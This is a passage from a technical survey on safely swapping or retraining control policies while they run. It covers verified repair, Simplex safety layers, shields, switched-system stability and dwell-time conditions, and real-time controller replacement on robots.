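Later repairs were faster because they could start from the previous one. Lv and colleagues report that repair was on average 17.3 times faster than full retraining, with a range of about 3.5 to 26, in the only three cases where full retraining succeeded. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the original ones.

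The proof covers every run that begins in one of the original starting states, which must lie outside the box. It covers the hot swap if the agent has stayed outside the box since it started, because the old and repaired policies are identical there and the repaired policy could also have reached the agent's current state. If the agent is inside the box or has passed through it, the proof may not cover its state.

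The delay matters more here than it did for the drones, which could continue their old missions in the meantime. An agent with a new obstacle in its path has no valid certificate until the repair is finished, and repairs took between 11 seconds and 15 minutes in these tests. Until then, it has to stop, keep away from the obstacle or rely on a runtime filter. Lv and colleagues also don't account for perception or model errors in their proof, though they suggest enlarging the unsafe region if engineers know how large the errors can be.

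### Repairing the policy

Kresse and colleagues start with a trained policy that fails verification and change it until it passes. Their network rounds each input to a cell in a finite grid and has one fixed action per cell. The policy is in effect a lookup table, which may have hundreds of millions of entries, so engineers can change the action for one cell without affecting the others.

Changing only the last action before an accident often doesn't help. If a car is already too close to the car in front and going too fast, no action can prevent the collision, so the correction has to come earlier. The repair procedure, ReachECO, runs a reachability analysis from the starting states until it finds a set of states from which the policy's action may break a rule. It then looks for a safe action there and, if there is none, goes back one step to look for one that keeps the agent safe for two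 steps, and so on. The corrections may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver searches for a combination that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original policy. The analysis then continues with the corrected policy.

This resembles the backward computation of the safe set in controller synthesis, except that ReachECO examines only the parts of the state space that the analysis reaches. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends. It returns either "unknown" or a policy that is safe from every starting state, for a fixed number of steps or forever.

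They tested ReachECO on three tasks. In the first, a car must not run into a slower car ahead. ReachECO repaired all five trained policies in 19 seconds on average, even when only collisions were labeled unsafe, and not the situations that made them inevitable. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The second task was the docking problem that the competition's entrants had failed to solve, with a larger starting region. Repairing and verifying each of three policies took 15 to 65 minutes. One policy needed no changes, one needed changes to 5 cells, and the third needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. None lost any reward.

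In the third task, a car had to steer past two obstacles. The original policy had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis could not rule out a collision after three steps. ReachECO corrected 39 cells in 42 seconds, including some that the simulated runs almost never visited. Either the simulations had missed a rare failure or the analysis was too pessimistic, but the distinction doesn't matter for certification.

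A proof that holds forever covers a hot swap from any state in the sets computed by the final analysis, because the analysis followed every possible continuation from those states. Software could quickly check whether the current state is in these sets at the moment of the swap. In the car-following task, the starting set alone contains about 96% of the states, within the range of distances considered, in which the car is closing in on the one ahead and can still avoid it, so the new policy could take over from almost any of them. In other tasks, the sets may cover only a narrow corridor around the usual routes, and the new policy has no guarantee if the old one has strayed outside it.

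Verification and repair happen before the new policy takes over, so the agent does not have to wait for them. The main obstacle is extending both to systems with more dimensions. Kresse and colleagues worked with low-dimensional systems and call this extension the most important challenge ahead.

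## Can a verified safety layer make it safe to swap an unverified policy?

A verified safety layer can make it safe to swap an unverified policy as long as the safety rules stay the same and the environment model is correct. The layer sits between the policy and the agent's machinery and replaces any action that could lead to a violation. Engineers need to prove only the layer correct, and only once, so the policy can be a network of any size. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such layers for learned systems that are too complex to verify completely, to limit what the learned part can do.

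### Simplex and the upgrade paradox

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University designed in the 1990s for upgrading control software while it runs. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted its research department's method for improving yield and quality. The plant held back because the technician who wrote the control code had left the company, and the last attempt to modify that code had halted production.

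Systems that must not fail often run copies of the same software on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues point out that this creates an "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

Simplex replaces the identical copies with two different programs, a complex new one that may contain errors and a simple one that engineers fully understand. Their outputs can differ as long as both satisfy the same requirements. Sha and colleagues compare the simple program to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive. Crenshaw (2008) writes in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* that the system keeps the safety of the simple program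 and gains the features of the complex one.

The original design replaces a running program in four steps:

1. The system starts the new program beside the old one.
2. It gives the new program the current inputs and any state information it needs, and monitors its output without using it.
3. It waits for that output to settle.
4. It turns off the old program's output and turns on the new program's.

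The simple program stays ready in case the new one misbehaves. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while members of the audience rewrote the control software and inserted bugs of their choice. Sha and colleagues report that the audience could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a plasma process used in making semiconductors.

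### The recovery region and the switching rule

The simple program is a fallback controller, and its proof covers only some states. The controller's recovery region R is the set of states from which it can follow the safety rules forever. R contains no unsafe state, and from any state in R, the controller's action leads to another state in R.

Before each action, the layer predicts the next state under the policy's proposed action. If that state lies in R, the layer allows the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback controller.

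*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a small rover that must stay at least 0.2 metres from every obstacle. Its fallback controller first brakes as hard as it can. The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and its maximum deceleration is 1.6 metres per second squared, so its longest braking distance is 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres. The paper adds a centimetre for obstacles that protrude between two sensors' lines of sight. At full speed, the rover is therefore in its recovery region only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away.

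Suppose the obstacle is 0.45 metres ahead and the policy proposes to continue at full speed. The rover makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and would travel 8 centimetres in that time, leaving it 0.37 metres from the obstacle. This is outside the region, so the fallback controller brakes now, while there is still enough room. If the layer checked only the current state, the rover would advance to 0.37 metres before braking, stop 0.17 metres from the obstacle and violate the rule.

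In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) left out this prediction when they used a neural network to control a real pendulum. They did so because computing time was short and their recovery region was much smaller than the true one, so a state just outside it was probably still recoverable. They saw no failures, but they acknowledge that the guarantee requires the prediction.

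In the original Simplex, the policy stayed disabled after a switch until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues' version returns control to the policy automatically once the state is well inside the region. The rover's policy resumes control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch during the next four steps.

Engineers can rarely compute the recovery region exactly. If their estimate includes a state from which the fallback controller cannot recover, the guarantee fails. If the estimate is too small, the fallback controller takes over unnecessarily, and the agent loses the benefit of the better policy. Nesti and colleagues approximated the region by an ellipsoid and tested points on its border in simulation, with the physical parameters varied by 5%. They found no unrecoverable point, though sampling cannot rule one out.

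Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge the safe region in two ways for a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its path. They compute a separate region for each range of path curvature, and at run time the robot uses only those that match the curves just ahead. They also prepare several fallback controllers, for example with different speeds, and allow an action if at least one of them could recover from the resulting state.

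### Neural policies behind a fallback controller

Keeping an unverified neural policy in control most of the time can improve performance. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) simulated a small power grid with solar panels, in which the voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. They obtained the recovery region from a barrier certificate for the fallback controller. In three versions of the grid, the neural policy brought the voltage close to its target in 29% to 34% less time than the fallback controller, and the safety layer never intervened.

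To test the switching rule, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a policy that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the fallback controller took over after an average of 127.4 steps, and the policy would have broken the safety rule after an average of 130.2. A step lasts 3.2 milliseconds, so the switch came about 9 milliseconds before the violation would have occurred.

The safety layer needs little computing time. On the pendulum, checking whether the state was in the recovery region took less than half a microsecond, while computing the network's output took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. On Jäger and colleagues' physical robot, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between two commands. The robot stayed safe under injected faults.

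The layer must also keep working if the policy's software crashes. Nesti and colleagues run the network and the safety functions in two isolated virtual machines on the same board, and only the machine with the safety functions can access the motor. A monitor in that machine also switches to the fallback controller if no fresh command from the network arrives in time. This would help during a hot swap, because a new network may take a while to load.

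Phan and colleagues used the layer to retrain a policy while the system was running. Whenever the fallback controller was in charge, the network kept proposing actions that the system did not carry out. A simulation predicted the outcome of each, and training penalised those that would have taken the system out of the recovery region. They did this for the rover and for a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a diabetic patient. They had deliberately undertrained the pancreas policy. The table compares how the networks performed without the layer before and after retraining, from the same 1,000 random starting states.

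| System | Retraining updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action, before | Runs with an unrecoverable action, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 70,974 | 100 | 8 |
| Artificial pancreas | 61 | 1,000 | 0 |

The rover also reached its target in 970 runs instead of 865. Three million more samples of ordinary training improved it much less. Each update produces a new policy, so the policy was in effect replaced thousands of times during operation. The same proof covered every version, whereas the methods of the previous section would have required engineers to certify each one or, with SafeAdapt, keep its weights inside a box.

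### Shields and the safe set

A fallback controller's recovery region contains only the states from which its one strategy works. If that strategy is braking, the region excludes states where a rover is too close to an obstacle to stop but might still be able to steer around it. A shield allows the rover to steer because it uses the safe set, which contains every state from which some strategy can keep the rules forever. The shield lets through every action that is certain to keep the agent in the safe set and replaces all others.

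Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute the safe set by repeatedly removing bad states. The algorithm starts with S₀, the set of all states that break no rule, and then applies

Sᵢ₊₁ = {states in Sᵢ with an action whose every possible outcome lies in Sᵢ}

until a round removes nothing. An outcome includes anything the environment may do in the meantime. The result is the same set that controller synthesis finds when it builds up the unsafe states from the other side.

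The cart example shows why a single round may not be enough. Suppose the cart may put parcels down only at B and must never be loaded in the corridor C, and the outer route D can close permanently whenever the cart is not on it. There are eight states with D open and six with D closed, because the cart cannot be at D when it is closed.

| Round | States removed | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
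| 1 | Loaded in C, with D open or closed | The rule is already broken | 12 |
| 2 | Loaded at A, with D closed | The only way out leads through C | 11 |
| 3 | Loaded at A, with D open | D may close before the cart sets off | 10 |
| 4 | None | | 10 |

The shield has a list of permitted actions for each of the ten remaining states. It permits a move from B into C if the cart is empty and blocks the move if the cart is loaded.

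Corsi and colleagues also require the shield to replace an action only if that action could take the agent out of the safe set. If several safe replacements exist, the shield chooses the one numerically closest to the policy's proposal. How to choose the replacement that is best for the agent in the long run remains an open problem.

### Why the policy can change at any moment

The safety proof for a shield is a short induction. Let S be the safe set, and for each state s in S, let A(s) be the actions that lead only to states in S. The algorithm removes any state without such an action from S, so A(s) is never empty.

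1. The agent starts in a state in S.
2. Suppose the agent is in a state s in S after some number of steps. The policy proposes an action. If the action is in A(s), the shield lets it through, and otherwise it substitutes one that is. Either way, the next state is in S.
3. The agent is therefore in S after every step. No state in S breaks a rule, so the agent never breaks one.

The argument doesn't depend on any property of the policy, so the policy may be untrained or change at every step, and engineers can swap it at any moment without knowing the agent's state. Corsi and colleagues state the guarantee for every learned policy, including those whose next action depends on everything that has happened so far. This covers a series of policies swapped at fixed times, because the series counts as one such policy.

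The same induction works for Simplex, with the recovery region in place of S. If the proposed action would take the system out of the region, the layer uses the fallback controller's action, which keeps the system inside. Damare and colleagues prove a version for systems that move continuously, where the layer must also ensure that the system stays safe between decisions.

The safety of the swap no longer depends on a state mapping. A recurrent network that starts with a blank memory may choose poor actions, but the shield blocks any that would break a rule. However, the shield has to keep its own memory through the swap. If the cart had no load sensor, the shield would have to record each pick-up and put-down, and erasing that record while the cart was on its way to B could let a loaded cart into the corridor. The shield also has to keep running during the swap and choose a permitted action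 itself if no policy proposes one.

### What the layer leaves open

The proof holds only in the environment model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, consider a pendulum-balancing cart whose damaged wheels increase friction. The recovery region computed for the intact cart may contain states from which the damaged cart cannot recover. Their design adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's behaviour departs from the model and switches to a robust fallback controller if the estimate exceeds a threshold. This requires working sensors and actuators, and known limits on the departure.

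Smaller errors in the model matter too. When Jäger and colleagues simulated their robot with the equations used in the proof, the safety layer only had to predict one step ahead. They needed a more realistic simulator to find out how far ahead it had to predict on a real robot.

A safe agent can also fail to do its job. In the example with the closable route, the shield blocks every pick-up, so the cart never delivers anything. In simulations by Corsi and colleagues, shielded robots sometimes got stuck, which is a known problem with shields.

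The artificial pancreas has a similar gap. An overdose of insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the controller has no way to counteract it, so the fallback controller turns off the pump. The safety layer's rule covers only low blood sugar. If a bad update made the policy constantly propose overdoses, the pump would stay off whenever a dose was risky, and the patient's blood sugar could climb too high without breaking the rule.

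A layer can also hide that a policy has become worse. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum behind a filter that replaced every unrecoverable action with the fallback controller's action. When they tested the networks without the filter, those trained with either of two algorithms proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 of 500 steps on average. Networks trained with a penalty for such actions never proposed one.

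The experiment compared training methods, but it is also relevant to policy updates. With the filter in place, neither kind of network would have let the pendulum fall, so accident records would not have shown a difference between them. Operators who replace a policy behind a safety layer should therefore record how often the layer intervenes. Before the switch, they can run the new policy alongside the old one, as in the original Simplex procedure, and count the new policy's proposals that the layer would have rejected. That count covers only situations that the old policy gets into.

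Sha and colleagues' original Simplex could also detect poor performance, because it checked the new program against performance requirements, such as response time, as well as safety requirements. In a version with three computers, one controls the plant and the other two can vote it out if it violates the requirements. A minority of computers running improved software can then take control, which resolves the upgrade paradox.

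### When the rules change

The induction starts from a state in the safe set, and changing the rules changes that set. If the owners only drop a rule, the new safe set contains the old one, so the new shield can take over at any moment. If they add a rule, some states in the old safe set may lie outside the new one.

Banning loaded carts from the corridor reduces the safe set from eight states to seven for the cart without the closable route. If the ban takes effect while the loaded cart is in C, the new shield has no list of permitted actions for that state, and swapping the policy as well would not change that.

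The old shield could stay in force until the agent enters the new safe set. This keeps the old rules, but the agent might never enter that set. Synthesis-based update solves this problem with a controller that steers the agent into the new safe set while obeying the old rules and the transition requirement. The new shield can then take over, and any policy can run behind it.

Engineers could therefore use a safety layer when the policy changes and synthesis when the rules change. The synthesised controller would only have to do the steering and could leave the agent's task to the network.

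This combination would also get around the requirement that the old controller be an explicit finite machine, which a network is not. A shield is a finite machine, and it permits every action that a network behind it can take, so the synthesis could use the shield in place of the network. The synthesis would then have to cover states that the network never reaches, and it might find no solution where an exact description of the network would allow one.

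### Combining shields at run time

Even when the agent is in a good state for the change, computing the new shield may take too long if the rules change often. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that explores unknown terrain and sees obstacles only when it gets close. Each new obstacle adds a rule, and the robot needs a shield that respects all the obstacles currently in view. In their coarsest model, the visible area consists of 400 squares, each blocked or free, so preparing a shield for every possible arrangement would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) problems.

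The dynamic shield needs only one list of actions per square, which an algorithm computes before the robot sets out. Each list contains all the actions that are safe if that square is blocked. During the run, the robot combines the lists for the squares that turn out to be blocked into a controller product, which keeps only the actions that all of those lists permit.

The product can leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose one rule bans loaded carts from C and another bans them from D, and the robot may still put parcels down only at B. For a loaded cart at A, the first rule permits only the move to D and the second permits only the move to C, so no action satisfies both.

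Running the safe-set algorithm again on the product repairs this. The algorithm treats every forbidden action as leading to an unsafe state and removes states until each remaining one has a permitted action. For the cart, it removes the loaded state at A and therefore blocks the pick-up that leads there. The five remaining states are the four empty ones and the loaded one at B, where the cart may put its parcel down.

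Corsi and colleagues prove that the repaired product permits exactly the same actions as a shield computed from scratch for the combined rules. Computing the repair is faster because the product has already excluded many actions. The equivalence holds for the grid model of the robot. This model is a conservative approximation of the real robot's movements, so the shield may block some safe actions.

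The method was tested in simulation on 70 randomly generated navigation problems, using a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Finer grids allow more precise shields but increase preparation time.

| Side of a grid square | Building the model | Computing the 1-square solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

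During the run, each new shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds to compute on average, up to five times faster than starting from scratch. The robot in the model makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so a shield that takes a few seconds can't be recomputed for every decision.

Switching shields can also be unsafe, because a newly visible obstacle may leave the robot's current state outside the new safe set. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything beyond the visible area as unsafe, so each shield must be able to keep the robot inside the area that was visible when the shield was computed. If the robot's state is outside a new shield's safe set, the old shield stays in force until a later shield's safe set contains the state. They prove that, as long as the obstacles do not move, the robot always has a safe action.

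This handover works because the old shield keeps the robot in an area where it has already seen every obstacle, which also satisfies the new rules. The cart's old shield doesn't satisfy the new rule, because it allows loaded carts in the corridor that the rule closes to them.

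## Why can switching between two safe policies be unsafe?

Switching between two safe policies can be unsafe because neither policy's safety proof covers a run that passes from one to the other. The new policy may be unable to recover from the state in which it takes over. Even if it can recover every time, frequent switches can add up to a failure that neither policy would cause alone.

A finite model can hide both problems. In the cart's eight-state model, the drive from C to B is a single event and the cart has no speed. The synthesised update takes the loaded cart to B and then adopts the new rules. This plan is correct in the model, but if a real cart switches at that moment to a policy that brakes more gently, it may roll past B.

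### Two stable policies that diverge together

A policy is stable if it brings the machine back to a target state after a disturbance. *Studies in Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1995) gives the classic example of two stable policies that drive a machine ever further from its target when the machine alternates between them. The machine's state is two numbers, x and y, both zero at the target. Each policy corresponds to a matrix that determines how fast x and y change.

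| Policy | First row of the matrix | Second row | Change in x per second | Change in y per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1, 1 | −10, −0.1 | −0.1x + y | −10x − 0.1y |
| B | −0.1, 10 | −1, −0.1 | −0.1x + 10y | −x − 0.1y |

Under either policy alone, the state circles the target in a slowly shrinking ellipse, taking about half a second for each quarter-turn. A's ellipse is about three times as long in the y direction as in the x direction, and B's is the reverse. The next table gives the distance from the target after each quarter-turn, starting from x = 1, y = 0. In the last column, A goes first and the policies switch after every quarter-turn.

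| Time | A alone | B alone | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 s | 3.0 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 s | 0.91 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 1.49 s | 2.7 | 0.27 | 27 |
| 1.99 s | 0.82 | 0.82 | 82 |

The distance triples at every quarter-turn because each policy is active only while its ellipse leads away from the target. If B runs first and the switches happen at the same times, each policy is active only while its ellipse leads toward the target, and the distance falls to 0.008 within two seconds. Branicky's rule produces the bad timing without an adversary, by applying B when x and y have the same sign and A when they have opposite signs.

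Suppose a safety rule requires the machine to stay within 10 units of the target. From this starting state, the machine stays within about 3 units under A alone and within 1 under B alone, but alternating between them breaks the rule after just over one second.

*Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (Branicky, 1998) describes a method that gives each policy its own energy function, or Lyapunov function. This function, which need not represent physical energy, is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as long as the policy is in charge. The function 10x² + y² works for A, and x² + 10y² works for B. Each falls by about 18% per second under its own policy. At the first swap, the state is x = 0, y = −3.0, where A's energy has fallen from 10 to 9.1 but B's energy is 91. The swap doesn't move the state, but the energy that now has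 to fall is ten times as high.

Branicky proves that switching among a finite number of policies is stable if each policy's energy is no higher at each takeover than it was at that policy's previous takeover. In the diverging run, A's energy rises from 10 at its first takeover to about 820 at its next, one second later. Switching between the same two policies is stable if A controls the states on one side of a straight line through the target and B controls those on the other. Each policy then completes half a turn before the swap, and each half turn brings the state almost 10% closer to the target.

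The problem also arises in real machines. Branicky analysed aircraft control systems that switch between a controller that follows the pilot's inputs and one that limits the wing's angle to the airflow. Engineers typically checked the stability of these systems only through extensive simulation. Branicky proved stability for the case where both controllers are linear and the pilot's input is zero.

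### The region from which a policy can recover

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) defines a region of attraction as the set of starting states from which a system is certain to converge to the desired resting point. A single switch is safe, in the sense that the system will still converge, if the current state lies in the new policy's region of attraction.

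Suppose a machine is tilting by x degrees, and its tilt grows by x degrees per second if nothing pushes back. The old policy pushes back at three times the tilt, up to a limit of 2 degrees per second. The new policy does the same, but its limit is 1 degree per second to save power. The old policy can bring the machine upright from any tilt below 2 degrees, which is its region of attraction, while the new policy's region of attraction contains only tilts below 1 degree. At a tilt of 1.5 degrees, the old policy reduces the tilt by 0.5 degrees per second. If the software swaps policies at that point, the tilt grows by 0.5 degrees per second instead and the machine falls over. The software therefore has to check that the tilt is below 1 degree before a swap.

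A machine may break a safety rule before it recovers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore restricts the region to states that satisfy the safety rules and requires that no run can leave the reduced region. In Branicky's example with the limit of 10, the states where A's energy is at most 100 form such a region for A, and the same threshold works for B. A check at every swap would allow the first change from A to B, because B's energy is 91. Half a second later, it would block the change back to A, because A's energy would be 820. B would keep running, and the machine would never exceed the limit.

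This check keeps the machine safe no matter how often the software tries to swap policies, for the same reason that the recovery region in Simplex does. The check does not ensure that the machine will settle at its target.

*Reachability Guarantees for Cart-Pole Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) proves a complete handover from a controller that swings up a pendulum on a moving cart to one that balances it. The balancing controller takes over once the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and angular speed are all within fixed limits. The proof requires every state within those limits to lie in the balancing controller's certified region. No run leaves that region, so the system never has to switch back.

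### Delivering the state to the next policy

If the current state lies outside the new policy's region, the old policy may be able to bring it inside. In the tilting machine, the old policy takes about 0.7 seconds to reduce the tilt from 1.5 degrees to 1 degree, and the new policy can take over just after that. This is the continuous version of driving the loaded cart to B before the rules change.

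Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, turn this into a general method. Their robot uses a flat paddle to bat a thrown ball until the ball comes to rest at a chosen spot on the paddle. An obstacle divides the workspace, so the robot cannot carry the ball all the way and has to let go of it for a while. Each available controller can handle only some of the ball's possible positions and speeds. Burridge and colleagues combine them by working backwards from the goal:

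1. They start with the controller that brings the ball to its final resting place. Its region of attraction becomes the lowest cell.
2. They look for controllers whose own goal lies inside a region they have already included. The new states that these controllers can handle become higher cells.
3. They repeat this until the cells cover the states the robot may encounter.

This resembles the layered attractor computation in controller synthesis, with whole regions in place of single states. The robot always uses the controller for the current cell. Every handover leads to a lower cell, so without disturbances the number of swaps is limited and the ball reaches its goal. The robot stores no plan, so if something knocks the ball off course, the controller for the ball's new state takes over, provided that a cell contains that state. Disturbances must be rare enough to leave time for recovery.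 If no cell overlaps the obstacle, the ball never hits it while the combined controller is in charge.

*Sequential Composition of Walking Motions for a 5-Link Planar Biped Walker* (Westervelt and Grizzle, 2002) applies the idea to a two-legged robot. Each controller produces a stable walk at one fixed speed, and composing them lets the robot walk at several speeds.

Engineers can use the same method to replace a policy. If the old policy's goal lies outside the new policy's region, they need an intermediate controller with the old goal in its region and its goal in the new policy's region. If the old policy is an unverified network, it may never reach either region, so a fallback controller with a known goal would be a better starting point.

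### How far apart swaps must be

Software cannot always check the state before a swap, for example because a sensor is unreliable or the swaps follow a fixed schedule. The alternative is to leave enough time between swaps for each policy to undo the damage done by the last one. Suppose every policy's energy falls at a rate of at least λ, and a swap raises the relevant energy by at most a factor μ. After t seconds and N swaps, the energy is at most

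μᴺ × e^(−λt)

times its starting value. This bound shrinks towards zero if swaps are, on average, more than ln(μ)/λ seconds apart.

For μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the minimum average time between swaps is ln(4)/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. From one swap to the next, the bound grows by 47% if swaps happen every 2 seconds and falls by 46% if they happen every 4 seconds.

For Branicky's pair, μ is 10 and λ is 0.2 per second, so the condition requires swaps to be more than 11.5 seconds apart on average. The destabilising swaps came every half-second. The condition is hardly stricter than necessary here, because badly timed swaps every 11.4 seconds would each raise the energy by about 2%.

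*Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) introduced the averaged version of this condition. Earlier work required a minimum time between any two swaps. The averaged version requires only that any period of t seconds contains at most N₀ + t/τ swaps, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, allows occasional bursts. Hespanha and Morse prove that a large enough τ makes switching stable for any closed and bounded family of stable linear policies, whatever the chatter bound. The result extends to nonlinear policies whose energy functions satisfy the same conditions.

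A burst of switches can still be dangerous. If N₀ is 3 and μ is 4, the energy may rise to 4³ = 64 times its starting value before it falls. Stability means the machine eventually settles, but a machine with a strict safety limit also needs enough room below that limit for the temporary rise.

The condition also assumes that all policies have the same resting point. *Practical Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems under Dwell Time* (Cinto, Vallarella et al., 2026) covers systems with modes that do not all rest at the desired operating point. With a minimum time between swaps, its method can keep the state in a certified region around that point but cannot bring it to rest there. Retrained networks are likely to need this weaker guarantee, because two versions rarely settle in exactly the same place.

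Dwell time matters for Simplex too, because the safety layer may switch back and forth between the fallback controller and the policy. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* uses the average dwell time to decide when the policy may resume control. Nesti and colleagues instead let their neural network resume control of the pendulum only once the state has reached a smaller region inside the recovery region. Jäger and colleagues treat their set of fallback controllers as a switched system, so that the robot can also switch safely between fallback controllers during a recovery.

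### What continual retraining requires

Continual retraining may produce a new policy every few seconds or even at every step. The dwell-time condition limits how much the energy may rise at each swap. The table gives the limits for λ = 0.5 per second.

| Average time between versions | Growth factor μ must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.05 |
| 1 s | 1.65 |
| 10 s | 148 |

Versions can therefore differ a great deal if they arrive every ten seconds, but their energy functions must be almost identical if they arrive ten times a second. Small training steps may well produce versions that similar, but engineers have to prove the bound on μ. They also need to find an energy function and a decay rate for every version before it takes over, which is hard for the same reasons that neural networks are hard to certify in general.

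Small changes can also add up over many switches. If each version's energy function gave slightly lower values than the last for the same state, the energy could stay low while the machine drifted away from its target. Hespanha and Morse rule this out by requiring all the energy functions to lie between the same two bounds.

Branicky's main theorem also doesn't cover an endless series of versions, because it allows only a finite number of policies. Another of Branicky's theorems allows infinitely many if they belong to a closed and bounded family and their energy functions vary continuously across it. Each policy's energy when it takes over must also be no higher than its predecessor's energy was when the predecessor took over. Software could check this last condition before installing a new version. With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5, waiting 2.8 seconds always satisfies it, and the software could swap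 earlier if the condition were already met. The weight ranges that SafeAdapt computes would provide a closed and bounded family, but SafeAdapt provides no energy functions.

If all versions share one energy function, μ is 1, ln(μ) is 0, and engineers can swap versions at any moment. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, report that whenever arbitrary switching between linear policies is stable, such a common energy function exists. Engineers could therefore fix an energy function before retraining starts and reject every version that fails to reduce it. This might exclude good policies. If they fixed A's energy function in Branicky's example, they would have to reject B, which is stable by itself.

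The rule for choosing between versions can also slow down the swaps. Hespanha and Morse analyse a supervisor that picks one of m controllers for a machine whose exact behaviour is unknown. It keeps a running score of how badly each controller's model predicts the machine, and old errors gradually count for less. The supervisor replaces the current controller only if its score is at least 1 + h times the best score. The average time between swaps is then at least

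ln(1 + h) / (2rm)

where r is the rate at which old errors lose weight. With h = 1, r = 0.01 per second and five controllers, this is about 7 seconds, even with measurement noise. With fifty controllers, it is only 0.7 seconds. Retraining that keeps adding candidates would therefore erode the guarantee.

### Certified switching between neural controllers

Recent work has certified neural controllers and analysed switching with neural networks, but mostly as separate problems. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* trains a neural controller together with an energy function, then formally verifies the region of attraction by extending an existing neural network verifier to handle the derivatives in the equations of motion. This method certifies one controller at a time. It could supply the region a new network needs for a safe swap, but it does not bound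 the growth factor between two networks.

*Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses neural networks to represent the several energy functions in Branicky's method, which makes suitable functions easier to find for complicated systems. The paper covers switches that depend on the state, as in Branicky's example. A policy swap that happens whenever training finishes can occur in any state, so engineers would still need a dwell-time condition or a check at the moment of the swap.

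### Carrying out the swap within a control cycle

All these results assume the swap is instantaneous. A robot's control loop may run 1,000 times a second, so each command has to be ready within a millisecond. Loading a new controller from disk and allocating memory for it can take longer, so the motors would miss commands if the control loop did this work itself.

Lim and Clites (2026), in *LITHE*, describe a system that replaces the controller of a running robot without interrupting such a loop. It uses a small computer that costs 250 dollars, with four processor cores. One core runs only the control loop, and the swap takes four steps:

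1. Another core compiles the new controller, which takes about 2.5 seconds, while the old one keeps running.
2. A loader program on a separate core from the control loop puts the new controller into memory and sets a flag.
3. The control loop checks the flag at the end of each cycle and switches to the new controller with a single processor instruction.
4. The loader program removes the old controller from memory.

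The new controller also needs the old one's memory. Many controllers include an integral term, which adds up past errors. When a robot arm holds a weight still at the right height, the current error is zero, so the integral term may supply all the torque that holds the weight up. If the new controller starts this sum at zero, the arm sags. Controllers also smooth noisy velocity measurements. If a filter moves 10% of the way to the latest measurement in each cycle and starts at zero while the arm is moving, it takes 22 cycles to reach 90% of the true velocity. Until then, the controller brakes too weakly.

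LITHE keeps these values in shared memory outside the controllers, so the new controller can continue from them. In effect, its state mapping copies each value unchanged, which is correct only if both controllers use the values in the same way. Suppose the sum of past errors is 0.5 and the old controller multiplies it by 4, for a torque of 2. If the new controller multiplies it by 8, the torque jumps to 4. To keep the torque steady, the mapping would have to halve the sum. Lim and Clites acknowledge that controllers with entirely new kinds of memory remain a challenge. LITHE stores a limited amount of recent data from which such a controller can estimate its starting values, but this does not ensure a smooth transition.

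Lim and Clites measured the timing under two heavy computing loads, each for five minutes (300,000 cycles). Sending a command took at most 98.3 microseconds, about a tenth of a cycle, and no command left more than 3.11 microseconds off schedule. They then swapped controllers on a one-joint robot arm carrying a load that its original controller did not account for. A language model wrote two controllers to measure the effect of gravity on the arm and a third to compensate for it. During the three swaps, sending a command took at most 57.6 microseconds, and the loop missed no deadline. The arm's root-mean-square tracking error fell from 71.7 degrees under the badly tuned original controller to 43.0 degrees just after the last swap and 18.9 degrees later in the run. When Lim and Clites froze the high-level software for 1.5 seconds, the control loop kept running and the arm held its load.

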